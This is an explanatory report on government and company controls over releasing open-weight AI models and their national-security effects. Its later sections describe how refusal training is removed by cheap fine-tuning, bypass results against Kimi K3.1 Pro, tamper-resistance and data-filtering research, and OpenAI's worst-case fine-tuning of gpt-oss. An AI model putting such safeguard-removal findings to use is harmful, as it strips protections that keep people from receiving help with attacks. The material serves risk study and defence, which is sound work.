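# Government and company controls on the release of open AI models, and their effect on national security

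## Open models and who handles them between training and use

Controls on the release of open AI models are the laws, agreements and company decisions that determine whether, when and on what terms a developer may release a finished model to the public. An open model is one whose central file anyone can download and run on their own computer. With most of the best-known AI products, the company keeps the file and sells answers over the internet. Governments see open release as a national security concern because a capable model helps its user write software, do research or look for weaknesses in computer networks, and a developer that has published the file can no longer choose who gets this help. One security argument for open release is that companies and public bodies can run a model without depending on the firm that made it.

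The question has become more urgent as open models have improved. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated that the best open models were about three months behind the closed models on sale to the public in early December 2026.

### What is in the file

A language model is physically a very long list of numbers, called weights. The developer starts from arbitrary values, has the model predict text and later attempt tasks, and after each round adjusts the numbers so that the next attempt is slightly better. By the end of training, the weights hold whatever the model has learned. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, describes weights as learned values that sit on top of a model's architecture and turn inputs into outputs. The architecture is the plan of the calculation, and separate software, called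 inference code, carries it out. Both are comparatively easy to obtain, whereas producing the weights requires an expensive training run.

The cost of hardware limits who can run the largest open models on their own premises, but hardly limits who can keep a copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in the autumn of 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard disk, but running the model at a useful speed takes a server full of specialised chips, owned or rented. Smaller models need less hardware. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as a model for Apple's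 M5 Ultra Mac Studio, a desktop computer.

Someone with hosted access sends requests to the provider's machines and gets answers back, but never has a copy of the model's weights. The provider can read the requests, refuse some of them, keep a record, close the account, and change or withdraw the model overnight. Someone who has the weights can alter the model and run it on a machine with no internet connection, where nobody else sees what it does. Their copy will keep working as it does today for as long as they keep the file, whatever the developer or a government later decides.

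The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on several thousand discharge letters, changing its weights slightly so that it writes letters in the hospital's own format. The same method can remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that a smaller or weaker model gains some of the stronger one's abilities. It requires only outputs, so it also works on closed models, but the provider may notice an account requesting millions of outputs and close it. With an open-weight model, someone can generate the outputs in private.

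### Open-weight, open-source and closed

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever the licence says and whether or not the developer has published anything else. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a current example. People often call such models "open-source AI", but public weights alone do not make a model open-source. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers the model only as a service, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.2, the highest-scoring closed model in Raschka's comparison.

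Open source requires much more than releasing the weights. The definition that the Open Source Initiative published in 2024 requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Because weights alone do not let anyone study how a model was made, the definition also requires the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers do not have to release all the data. A developer that trained on medical records, for example, may withhold the records but must describe them in detail.

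Few prominent models meet this standard. In its FAQ on *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative reports that volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit research groups, passed, as did Google's older T5. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms. The organisation says these results are not certifications and that it does not review individual systems. A recent release in the spirit of the definition is Olmicro, from the American research institute Ai2. *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) announces five small models, along with their training data, code and 1,707 snapshots of the weights taken during training. The largest model has 2.7 billion weights, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

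Lambert (2026) treats openness as a spectrum in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard. The lecture's main example of the middle of that spectrum is Nvidia's Nemotron models, because Nvidia publishes much of the data behind them, though not all.

The distinction between open-weight and closed models matters most for national security, because the weights are enough to run the model. The 2024 definition does not cover dangerous abilities, so a model can meet it in full and still be hazardous. Openness beyond the weights does help outsiders check a developer's claims. If a developer says it excluded some kind of material from the training data, outsiders who have only the weights can test how the model behaves but cannot inspect the data.

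### From the developer to the end user

Several parties handle a model before it reaches the user, and each has different opportunities to refuse, check or record something.

The developer handles a model first and has the most power over it, since it chooses the training data, tests the result and decides whether to publish the model at all. Moonshot AI, for example, opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users of its own apps and paid service on 23 October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. In the twelve days between, the model was closed in practice, so Moonshot could watch how people used it and could still have cancelled the release.

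Moonshot had also taken an earlier precaution by removing material related to cyberattacks from the model's training, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The company measured the effect with its own test, in which a model has to break into software through real flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3%. The released version therefore improved on Kimi K3 by about 48 percentage points, instead of the 57 it would have gained with the material left in. The developer decides for itself whether that is enough restraint, unless a government has secured a say beforehand. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta made a similar judgement in October, when it gave Muse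 Spark Open extra safety training and found that the model met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework.

The hosting platform handles the model next. The main one is Hugging Face, a website where developers post models for others to download, and Moonshot posted Kimi K3.1 Pro there. A platform could refuse to carry a model or ask for proof that somebody had tested it. It could also require users to register before downloading, log which accounts took a copy, and delete the file if a problem came to light. An investigator could use the log to see who had downloaded the model, but not what they did with it or whom they gave it to. A model can also be available from several platforms. Meta offered Muse Spark Open through Hugging Face and through services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so if one of the four had refused to carry it, users could have gone to the other three.

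Cloud companies can either run an open model themselves and sell hosted access to it, or rent out machines on which customers install the model. Amazon offers hosted access to its own open-weight model, Ergo. Customers can use Ergo through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, or download the weights from Hugging Face (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). A company that hosts a model can monitor requests and cut off abusers, just as the developer of a closed model can. A company that only rents out machines knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but usually not what they ask the model to do.

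Developers have their own reasons to want other firms to host their models. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, argues that publishing the weights made practical sense for a company short of capacity, because the model could then spread on other people's machines. Those machines need not use American chips, since Huawei has announced support for running Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own hardware. This matters for any plan to control the use of models through the supply of chips.

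Some developers use contracts to keep some control over the larger hosts. Lambert notes that the licences of Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open require firms that sell hosted access to sign a separate agreement above $20 million, and that the licence of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, requires a security review above $10 billion. The $20 million clauses seem to be commercial, but through them a developer would also know who its biggest hosts are, and it could use the same agreement to require those hosts to monitor users.

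Businesses that adapt the model also handle it, either after the cloud company or alongside it. Amazon (2026) says it released Ergo's weights partly because customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. Tools for adapting a model are often released with it. On the day Meta published Muse Spark Open, PyTorch, the open-source software project on which much AI development runs, announced support for fine-tuning the model on worked examples and training it by reward (*Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). An adapting business can test its version, keep records of its customers and turn some of them away. But the adapted model is no longer the one the developer examined. Meta's safety check covered the weights Meta published and gives no assurance about the versions other firms have since made from them.

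The end user may type into a company's app without knowing which model it uses. In that case, two or three firms could hold a record of the conversation. The user may instead download the weights from the platform and run them at home, where no one else can notice or refuse a request.

### Why a release is final

Constantin notes in passing that nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. A carmaker can recall a faulty car because dealers and registries know roughly where the cars are, but no register lists the copies of a model, and every download is a complete working copy that can produce more. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch. If the platform deletes the file, someone else can upload it again under another name. Copies uploaded by others already circulate without any emergency. In the timeline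 of open models in Lambert's lecture, the link for Meta's first LLaMA, from February 2023, leads to an upload by an account named "huggyllama", while the links for Meta's later models lead to Meta's own page.

A model's licence still applies to copies of the model, at least on paper. Several licences forbid certain uses, and the terms for the first three generations of Google's Gemma models also reserve a right for Google to restrict use remotely. It is hard to see how Google could exercise that right over a copy on a disconnected computer. In practice, a developer can enforce a licence only against people it can find and sue. Lambert notes that courts have not tested most of these terms, and that users have mostly not followed the milder ones, such as the duty to display a model's name.

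Withdrawing a model would still have some effect. Established cloud companies would probably stop offering it, new users would have more trouble finding it, and businesses that take legal advice would switch to other models. Withdrawal would least affect people who already had a copy and meant to misuse it, which is why so much of the argument about controls concerns the period before release.

### The releasers, and the choice for governments

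A fairly small number of companies make the leading open-weight models. In China they are Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek (models of the same name) and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM). In the United States they are Meta, Nvidia (Nemotron), Amazon (Ergo) and OpenAI, which released gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI still keeps its most capable models closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta also keeps Muse Wonder closed, a more advanced system than Muse Spark Open.

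The US government can influence the American half of this list directly, by agreement or by law, but the Chinese half only indirectly. That matters because the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the best American one in Raschka's comparison. If a rule stopped Amazon or Meta from publishing models, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be on a public website and an unknown number of disks. The government can also deal with the American cloud companies one by one, because there are few of them, but they can observe only the use that runs on their own machines. The businesses that adapt models are far more numerous, and many of them are doing what the advocates of open release hoped for.

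A government that wants to act therefore has to choose where in the chain to do so. It could ask developers to submit models for testing before release, or forbid some releases outright. It could impose duties on platforms and cloud companies, or leave distribution alone and focus on defending the likely targets. Each choice affects different people and has different drawbacks for research, commerce and influence abroad. Which of these parties should a government work with or constrain, and how would that help or harm national security?

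## How the security cost of a release is measured

A government that restrains a developer, a platform or a cloud company gives up some of the benefits of open release, so it needs an estimate of the harm it would prevent. That harm depends on the tools attackers already have as well as on the model's abilities. If they can already download a better model, another one gives them little, even if it would have looked dangerous a year earlier. Researchers and officials therefore try to estimate the marginal risk of a release, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do.

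### Marginal risk, absolute danger and total risk

Marginal risk is a difference between two expected harms:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

The security cost of a release is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. The expected harm without the release includes everything attackers can already do with existing open models, with ordinary tools such as search engines and hacking software, and with closed models, as far as those models' safeguards allow. Both figures count the harm that remains after defenders have acted. If a hospital uses the new model to find and repair flaws in its own network, the attacks it avoids reduce the expected harm with the release. The security cost can be negative, in which case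 the release makes people safer.

In a hypothetical country, computer intrusions cost $130 million a year. A new open model would let attackers do another $6 million of damage a year and let defenders prevent $2 million, so its marginal risk is $4 million a year. Its absolute danger is the damage it might cause in a world with no other AI, say $25 million. The total risk of all open-weight models is the amount yearly losses might fall if they all disappeared, say $20 million. An opponent of the release may have the $25 million or the $20 million in mind and a supporter the $4 million, so they can argue at length even if they agree on the facts.

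### The 2024 analyses and what has changed

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made marginal risk the centre of the debate about open models. Most of them worked at universities, but some worked at organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta and Hugging Face. They adapted a method from computer security, in which an analyst works through one threat at a time:

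1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could build new defences, perhaps with the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Six of seven earlier studies of misuse were incomplete when checked against this list. That did not make them wrong, but none of the six could show on its own that open models had increased harm.

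Kapoor and colleagues then assessed two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Free tools had done similar work for years, the team knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could run the same searches on their own systems, to which they have better access than attackers do. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an image model to depict a particular person and good defences seemed hard to build.

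The paper's conclusion about software flaws depended on its stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The paper also warned against treating closed models as safe by default, since their safeguards can fail and a provider cannot easily tell an attacker's search for flaws from a defender's.

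In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, applied the concept of marginal risk to policy in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report President Biden had ordered the previous October. The report counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for open models than for closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models. It also had to come from future models and add to the risk from those already public, because no rule could take the existing ones back.

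NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and restrict access or take other measures if the risks grew. It wanted officials to track, among other things, how long it took for abilities in closed models to appear in open ones. The agency conceded that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks, and that evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after the dangerous model was public.

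Some of that monitoring now takes place. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with closed American models. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed ones. The 2024 conclusion about software flaws now looks much less certain. Lambert, who works on open models, reconsidered the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) after a series of critical flaws came to light in October 2026. Evaluation practice has changed less. Most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with the tools and models already available, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

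### How analysts compute the lag

A developer either publishes the weights or does not, so nobody can observe both worlds in the definition. Analysts instead measure how long open models take to match closed ones, which is easier. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that this lag matters for security because it gives defenders who can use the best closed models time to prepare before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards.

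Raschka measures an open model's lag by counting the days from when a closed model on public sale first matched its score to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score. No open model had overtaken Kimi by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days by then, which is the source of the usual "three months" figure. Amazon's Ergo scored 323 and was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The method leaves out models that companies had built but not yet offered to the public.

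Other estimates use different measures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same work takes a person. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
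| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months (Chinese), 6 months (American) |

AISI's cyber estimate is a range because its two kinds of test gave different results. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated break-in to a company network, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI gives the break-in less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind.

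Barry's figure rests on GLM-5.3, the next version. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 160, between GPT-5.4's 157 in March and GPT-5.5's 162 in April, while the leading closed models scored 171. They add that some models' scores come from only a few tests. Moonshot had not yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) has since found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, which puts it four to five months behind at release.

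The measured lag of open models behind the frontier can depend on the test used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely explanation is that developers tune their models to the public tests, or that the questions leak into the training data. If so, public tests understate how far open models are behind the frontier.

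### Two American releases compared

These figures can be used to estimate how much an American release shortens defenders' head start. For any level of ability, the head start begins when defenders first get access to a closed model at that level and ends when an open-weight model matches it. A release shortens it by the time between the release and when another open model would have reached the same level. If another open model has already reached that level, the release does not shorten the head start.

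Amazon's Ergo is an example of a release below the best Chinese model. A closed model, Claude Fable 5, first reached Ergo's score on about 9 June 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed that score when its weights came out on 4 November, so defenders had a head start of at most 148 days. Amazon published Ergo 27 days after that, so its release took no preparation time away from defenders on general ability. The 148 days also show why the headline lag understates the preparation time for most abilities. Kimi's lag of 64 days applies only to its most advanced abilities, because closed models had reached the rest earlier.

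Suppose that an American company published the weights of a model as capable as the best closed model, on the day that closed model went on sale. Without this release, defenders could have expected to have until the next strong Chinese model to prepare. Kimi K3.1 Pro came 64 days after the closed model it matched and Kimi K3 came 95 days after, so the American release would take two to three months from defenders. In cyber, it would take four to seven months, by AISI's and Barry's estimates. If the Chinese lag were three months, releasing a model that matched a two-month-old closed one would take about a month.

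The American release would probably also speed up rival developers, who could fine-tune the model or distil it in private. These calculations leave out that effect. A frontier release could therefore shorten the head start on later abilities too. NTIA listed slowing such use by "countries of concern" among the arguments for restriction.

A release less capable than the best Chinese models may still carry risk, because price matters as well as ability. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker, but an attacker could run the attack nearly forty times with it for the same money.

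The harm from lost months depends on how they would have been used. Losing two months matters a great deal if software companies would have used them to repair serious flaws, and much less if the flaws would have stayed open anyway. Some defenders also gain from the release, particularly those who cannot send confidential data to an outside provider, and the definition requires analysts to subtract that gain. No one has yet reliably measured the harm or the gain, so the months are best used only to rank releases.

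### Where the measure can mislead

Suppose every developer follows a rule that a release may raise expected harm by no more than 2% above its current level. After ten releases, expected harm could be 22% higher, even though every developer kept to the rule. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, calls this "risk creep". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A developer can compare its model with the technology of 2023, before modern AI was widespread, or with the riskiest model available today, and company policies do not consistently specify which. A fixed baseline such as 2023 shows the total increase in risk, but the Forum notes that it could hold back careful developers while others release models with weaker safeguards. Developers could report both comparisons, which would take little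 extra work once they had run the tests.

A related difficulty arises when the baseline rises because competitors have released their own models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that the safety policies of at least six companies, including OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, took competitors' models into account. OpenAI's policy, for instance, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival had released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards, as long as this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Regulators in other industries also compare new systems with existing ones. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the current state of the art. But Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade its regulator to accept lower standards because a competitor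 had caused more deaths.

Total risk may not stay the same when a second company follows the first in releasing a model. Some harms grow with the number of users, and people can combine two models with different strengths to do what neither could do alone. A company may also misjudge its rival, since outsiders cannot see all of a model's safeguards.

Counting only the risk that each release adds also creates a logical problem. Suppose two companies each have an equally dangerous model ready to publish. If each expects the other to publish, each can truthfully say that its own release adds almost no risk, yet together they cause all of the harm. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* calls this reasoning "anti-cooperative" and argues that developers should coordinate so that nobody builds systems with unacceptable risks. NTIA made a similar point more mildly, writing that the existence of unsafe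 systems does not make it wise to distribute another. On the other side, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that progress in open models had made the dispute about access to Claude Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking abilities, moot.

The right baseline for measuring a release's effect on security depends on who is deciding. A single company has to take its rivals' releases largely as given, but a legislature that could bind all American developers should count the combined effect of all the releases its law would prevent. Both have to include existing Chinese models in the baseline, although negotiation may still affect future Chinese releases.

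Average scores can also mislead by hiding differences in specific dangerous abilities. Two models could both score 337 on a general index although one developer had removed virology from the training data and the other had not. Only the second model might help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Similarly, Moonshot cut material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an American model with a lower average score could still be better at hacking. AISI warns readers not to infer anything about other abilities from its cyber results, and the lag does vary by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, includes a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. An analyst who claims that a release adds nothing has to show this for each dangerous ability separately.

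Comparing models only by ability can also miss differences in their safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, but that the model refused none of the offensive cyber or risky biology tasks in the test. If the closed models refuse most such tasks, the release helps attackers even though stronger models are already on sale. The comparison can go out of date, because users keep fine-tuning a model after its release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a new evaluation.

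The effect of a release on security is hardest to measure for rare catastrophes. Suppose a release raises the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic that kills ten million people from 10 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000. Expected deaths rise by 100 a year, but the chance of no such epidemic in ten years only falls from 99.90% to 99.89%. A government would therefore learn almost nothing from a decade without an epidemic about whether it was right to allow the release. Estimates have to come from tests of what the model can do and from judgements about the other steps an attacker would need to complete.

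Even with a perfect estimate of expected harm, a government would still have to make a value judgment about how to weigh different risks. An expected-harm calculation treats 100 near-certain deaths a year as equal to a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of losing ten million people, but a government may reasonably want to spend more to avoid the second. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged other gaps in their method. It does not cover unforeseen dangers or provide a way to weigh a release's risks against its benefits, and they did not present it as a complete guide to release decisions.

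## Whether safeguards survive the release of the weights

Developers use several kinds of safeguard on open models, and some last longer than others. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. Many people who favour restrictions assume that nobody can keep an open model safe. If no safeguard lasts, an estimate of a release's marginal risk should ignore safeguards and count only what the model can do.

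### Safeguards around the model

The provider of a closed model runs filters and monitoring software alongside it. The filters, which are often smaller AI models, read each request and answer and block those that look dangerous. The monitoring software looks for suspicious patterns across many requests, and staff can ban an account or ask a customer for identification. None of these safeguards are in the weights. A developer can publish a filter with an open model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a user who runs the model can trivially switch the filter off.

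A cloud company that hosts an open model can put these safeguards back, and OpenAI has turned gpt-oss into a set of open filter models that any host can use. But anyone planning an attack has good reason to avoid such a host and run the weights on their own machine.

### Why refusals come off easily

In refusal training, which takes place late in a model's development, the developer gives the model dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. This changes when the model uses its knowledge, but leaves the knowledge in the weights. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) called the result "shallow safety alignment", because the training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. A model can look safe in testing while remaining almost as able to help with an attack as it was before the training.

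Safety training changes a model only slightly, so a small amount of further training can reverse it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an older experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters might weaken the refusals by accident.

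Safeguards on newer models can also be bypassed. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports tests of the leading open-weight model, carried out for the research organisation FAR.AI. Kimi complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% once the testers had bypassed its refusals. Users also share altered models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards appeared after its release.

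After a model's weights are released, its refusals still protect people who use it without modifying it. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) distinguishes accidental misuse from misuse by motivated attackers. Refusals help mainly with accidental misuse, but national security policy is mostly concerned with motivated attackers.

### Training models to resist tampering

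For several years researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. They call a model tamper-resistant if undoing its safeguards takes a lot of retraining. Some researchers simulated attacks during training to teach the model to withstand them. Others tried "unlearning", which means training a finished model further to remove its knowledge of a subject.

The inventors of these methods often reported that their models withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Other teams then attacked the same defences with much more success. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defence in these outside tests withstood a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) also found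 that such defences erode as training continues. It notes that an attacker wants a model that is both compliant and competent, so a defence succeeds if it prevents either.

*Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a defence that makes a model give wrong answers to dangerous questions after somebody has removed its refusals. The defended model got 16% of the critical elements of an answer right, compared with 52% for an undefended model. Further training on correct but harmless examples did not raise the defended model's score. The experiment covered only one model and a narrow range of attacks. The defence would probably work best against novices, since an expert could recognise many of the errors.

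### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this idea. The team, mainly from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text.

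The team wanted to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They first had another AI model list telling terms from about 24,000 scientific documents. Their strong filter then discarded every training document containing at least two of the terms, removing 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. This also threw out much harmless biology. A second version used a small AI classifier to re-examine the flagged documents in the final phase and kept the harmless ones, which cut the share removed in that phase to about 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

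The researchers measured the effect with questions about subjects close to weapons work, whose answers are not themselves dangerous. In the harder version of the test, where the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They still did about as well as an unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

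The team then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text it had filtered out. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the other defences.

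The whole 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may cost an attacker only tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think the text may be harder to get than the computing power, because someone has to know which material matters and collect it. The research dataset and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. If they are right, filtering would hinder an amateur much more than a state weapons programme with its own experts.

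Filtering failed as a safeguard when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. An AI system that can search the web could find such text itself. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped when the text was supplied. But no combination of defences stopped attackers who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with the same search tool could have found the text without the model, so the model's extra help may be limited in such cases.

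Later experiments have given mixed results. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to reducing the computing by a factor of only about 30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that process proteins instead of language. Models trained without viral proteins did worse on viral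 proteins but not on others, and the decline was greater in larger models.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with repeated training steps that made the model worse at medicine. Training a model of about one billion weights to match an unfiltered one at medicine then took 2.1 million tokens of medical text, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much, but still only about a ten-thousandth of the text in the model's original training.

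The gap between Glarou and Jaggi's 0.1 million tokens and the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* shows how much the results depend on the measure. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested a model with questions on a narrower subject. Medicine also overlaps heavily with the ordinary biology that Glarou and Jaggi left in.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that their measured resistance largely disappeared in runs of fewer than 300 steps. These runs do not settle what happens over 10,000 steps, and filtering may still be useful, but the results make it unsafe for a regulator to treat filtering as a guarantee.

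It is also uncertain how well filtering works in the most capable models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and a model that reasons well might work out some of what its developer left out of its training data. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved several other biology datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as a comparable OpenAI model without that halving. Halving is much milder than removal, so this result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*.

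Filtering training data seems to work for specialised facts that appear in a small share of documents. It has not reliably prevented toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Hacking knowledge is hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Moonshot, for example, removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but this lowered the model's score on break-in tasks only modestly.

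### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail and ask how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. They trained one version further on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

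The team compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" risk level under OpenAI's own rules. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

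| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how in biology | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Written questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek |
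| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both solved none | Not compared |

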